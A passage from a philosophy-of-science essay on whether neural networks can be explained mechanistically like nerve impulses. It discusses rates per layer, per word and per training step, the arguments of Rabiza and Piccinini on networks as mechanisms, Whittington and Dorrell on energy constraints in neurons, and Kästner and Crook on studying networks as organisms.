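A nerve impulse depends on potassium gates opening more slowly than sodium gates. If they opened equally fast, the two currents would largely cancel. Rabiza applies Machamer, Darden and Craver's account of mechanisms to neural networks and keeps rate and duration in the definition of an activity.

A network's calculations have an order, because a unit needs its inputs before it can compute its output, but they don't take any particular time. A computer could spend a millisecond or a day on each layer, and compute the units within a layer one at a time or all at once, and still get the same answer. So anyone who says that an activation in a language model rises quickly has to say whether they mean over layers, words or training steps. Suppose a direction's activation at one word is 2 after layer 10 and 5 after layer 16, a rate of 0.5 per layer. At layer 16, it might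 then climb from 5 to 9 over the next ten words, or 0.4 per word. Over 1,000 steps of training, its value on the same input might have grown from 3 to 5, or 0.002 per step.

Each rate needs a different explanation. The rate per layer depends on what the blocks between layers 10 and 16 add, the rate per word depends on the text, and the rate per training step is a subject for learning mechanics. The rate per layer also depends partly on the network's design. Adding a block with weights of zero after each of the six layers would halve the rate to 0.25 without changing any output.

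The arguments from oscillating cells apply only to systems with feedback. A single pass through an image classifier has none, so Bechtel's point that words alone can't explain feedback loops doesn't apply to it. Training does have feedback, and a weight that oscillates during training follows the same rule as the protein whose rhythm dies out or persists, with training steps in place of hours.

A language model also has feedback when it writes, because each word becomes part of the input for the next. If a model's own answers worked like the examples in Bigelow and colleagues' prompts, each answer in character would make further ones more likely. A small influence could then have a lasting effect, much as a brief signal does in the self-activating protein.

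Time in seconds matters only for the hardware that runs the network. Rabiza mentions a language model on a smartphone and image recognition in a self-driving car, where a processor that is too slow can make the system fail even if every calculation is correct. An explanation of that failure would have to include how long the processor took, but it would be about the hardware.

### Are networks mechanisms at all?

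Rabiza considers the objection that neural networks are abstract computations and not mechanisms. On a strict view, a full mechanistic explanation must describe the physical structure of the parts at every level. A neural network is usually a set of matrix operations run on a general-purpose computer, with no physical component for each unit, although some neuromorphic chips do have one. An explanation that met the strict standard would therefore also have to describe the computer.

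Rabiza's first reply uses the idea of a mechanism sketch, a description that deliberately leaves out some structural details. Such a description of a network doesn't specify whether the machine running it is electronic or mechanical, but it still constrains the hardware, because any such machine must keep the network's different numbers distinct and combine them in the right way.

This reply is fair, but it makes networks sound more incomplete than they are. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations and the account of modular addition both leave out physical details, but only the nerve's details helped answer questions people were asking about the phenomenon. By adding ion channels to the equations, biologists learned what to cut to stop sodium channels from shutting off. Adding voltages and transistors to the account of modular addition wouldn't help anyone understand why the network answers 3 + 5 with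 1 when it adds modulo 7.

Rabiza's other reply, taken from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, is that networks are functional mechanisms, systems whose parts have purposes. The purpose of a computing system is to manipulate numbers or symbols according to rules, and its parts contribute to that purpose whatever they are made of. Piccinini applies this even to an unbuilt Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes letters on a tape. Such a machine relates to a real computer roughly as a triangle in geometry relates to a triangular object.

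But if a purely mathematical machine can be a mechanism, then its activities are mathematical operations, and Bogen's distinction between activities and regularities mostly disappears. The reply therefore helps mechanists include neural networks, but it weakens their argument that a quantitative relation can't itself be the explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi face a related problem. They describe neural networks as abstract rather than physical systems, but they also require explanations to be ontic, which they define in terms of real, physical entities. They could avoid the conflict by treating the running program as the object of study. When an experimenter sets A to 0, the computer's memory physically changes, and the same change on another computer has the same effect on B, apart from rounding. An interventionist needs no more than this, so whether networks are genuine mechanisms matters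 much less to Woodward's account than to Craver's.

### Energy and the scale of a neuron

The material matters in a brain, because activity and strong connections use energy. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that this removes some of the arbitrary choices that make slopes in artificial networks hard to interpret. In the toy network where A affects B through M, the weights of 1.5 and 2 could be replaced by 15 and 0.2 without changing B. But if the weights carry a penalty equal to the sum of their squares, the penalty is 6.25 for the first pair and 225.04 for the second. The smallest penalty that still gives B = 3A is 6, when both weights are 1.73. The objection that a unit's scale is arbitrary is therefore weaker for neurons, and also for artificial networks whose training penalises large weights.

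Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, which also makes some directions better than others. Suppose two neurons represent two independent quantities, u and v, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. One neuron could represent u and the other v, or one could represent the sum of u and v and the other their difference, each divided by √2. The two schemes carry the same information, but the difference can be as low as −0.71, so the second neuron must add 0.71 to every value to keep its rate from going below zero. If energy use is the average squared rate, the two neurons together use 0.67 in the first scheme and 1.17 in the second. Whittington and Dorrell use this kind of argument to explain why single neurons in the brain often represent single, recognisable quantities.

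Whittington and Dorrell think few other biological details determine which algorithm a brain uses. Ion channels produce the nerve impulse, but in their view channels mostly support whatever algorithm the brain has, as the chemistry of silicon supports a computer program. If they are right, the discovery of channels was essential for explaining the impulse but tells us little about how circuits of neurons compute. For that question, brains and artificial networks would be in much the same position, and the missing lower level that dominated the Hodgkin-Huxley debate would matter less. They admit that their thesis is far from established, especially for vision, where nobody knows the brain's algorithm.

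### Studying networks as organisms

Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, mainly because programmers don't design the organisation that needs explaining. Programmers choose the number of layers, the activation functions and the training method, but training gives the parts their roles, often in ways nobody anticipated. For example, no one designed InceptionV1's curve circuit, which has about 50,000 weights. Researchers had to find it by grouping units by what they respond to and tracing the connections between the groups before they could rebuild it by hand.

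Kästner and Crook argue that artificial networks are more promising subjects than brains because researchers have complete access to them. This is their answer to critics who might object that biology is a poor model to follow, since biologists still don't understand the brain. They also reject the objection that networks are too tangled to divide into parts with separate functions. They say that the parts needn't be single units or layers, and that divisibility is a matter of degree, so only research can settle how far a network can be divided.

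None of the differences from biology undermines this argument. Complete access to a network makes the biologists' methods easier to use, and the straightforward explanation shows why researchers still need them. But Kästner and Crook say the similarity they mean is in research strategy, and sharing a strategy doesn't settle what counts as an explanation. Craver and Weber agree about the experiments on the nerve impulse but disagree about whether the Hodgkin-Huxley equations explain it. Researchers who study a language model as an organism could disagree in the same way about whether B = 3A explains what the model does.

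Comparing artificial networks with brains would tell us more if both arrived at the same methods. Kästner and Crook cite a principle from Cao and Yamins, which implies that systems that can do a complex task efficiently should end up working in similar ways. Whittington and Dorrell give an example in which artificial networks trained to track their position from their own movements learned the same kind of circuit that neuroscientists have found in flies and mammals. In such cases, an explanation of the artificial network may also explain something about the brain, despite the differences in material and timing. We don't yet know how often such cases occur, and the researchers who trained these networks had chosen a task with a simple, well-defined solution, which is to add up the movements.
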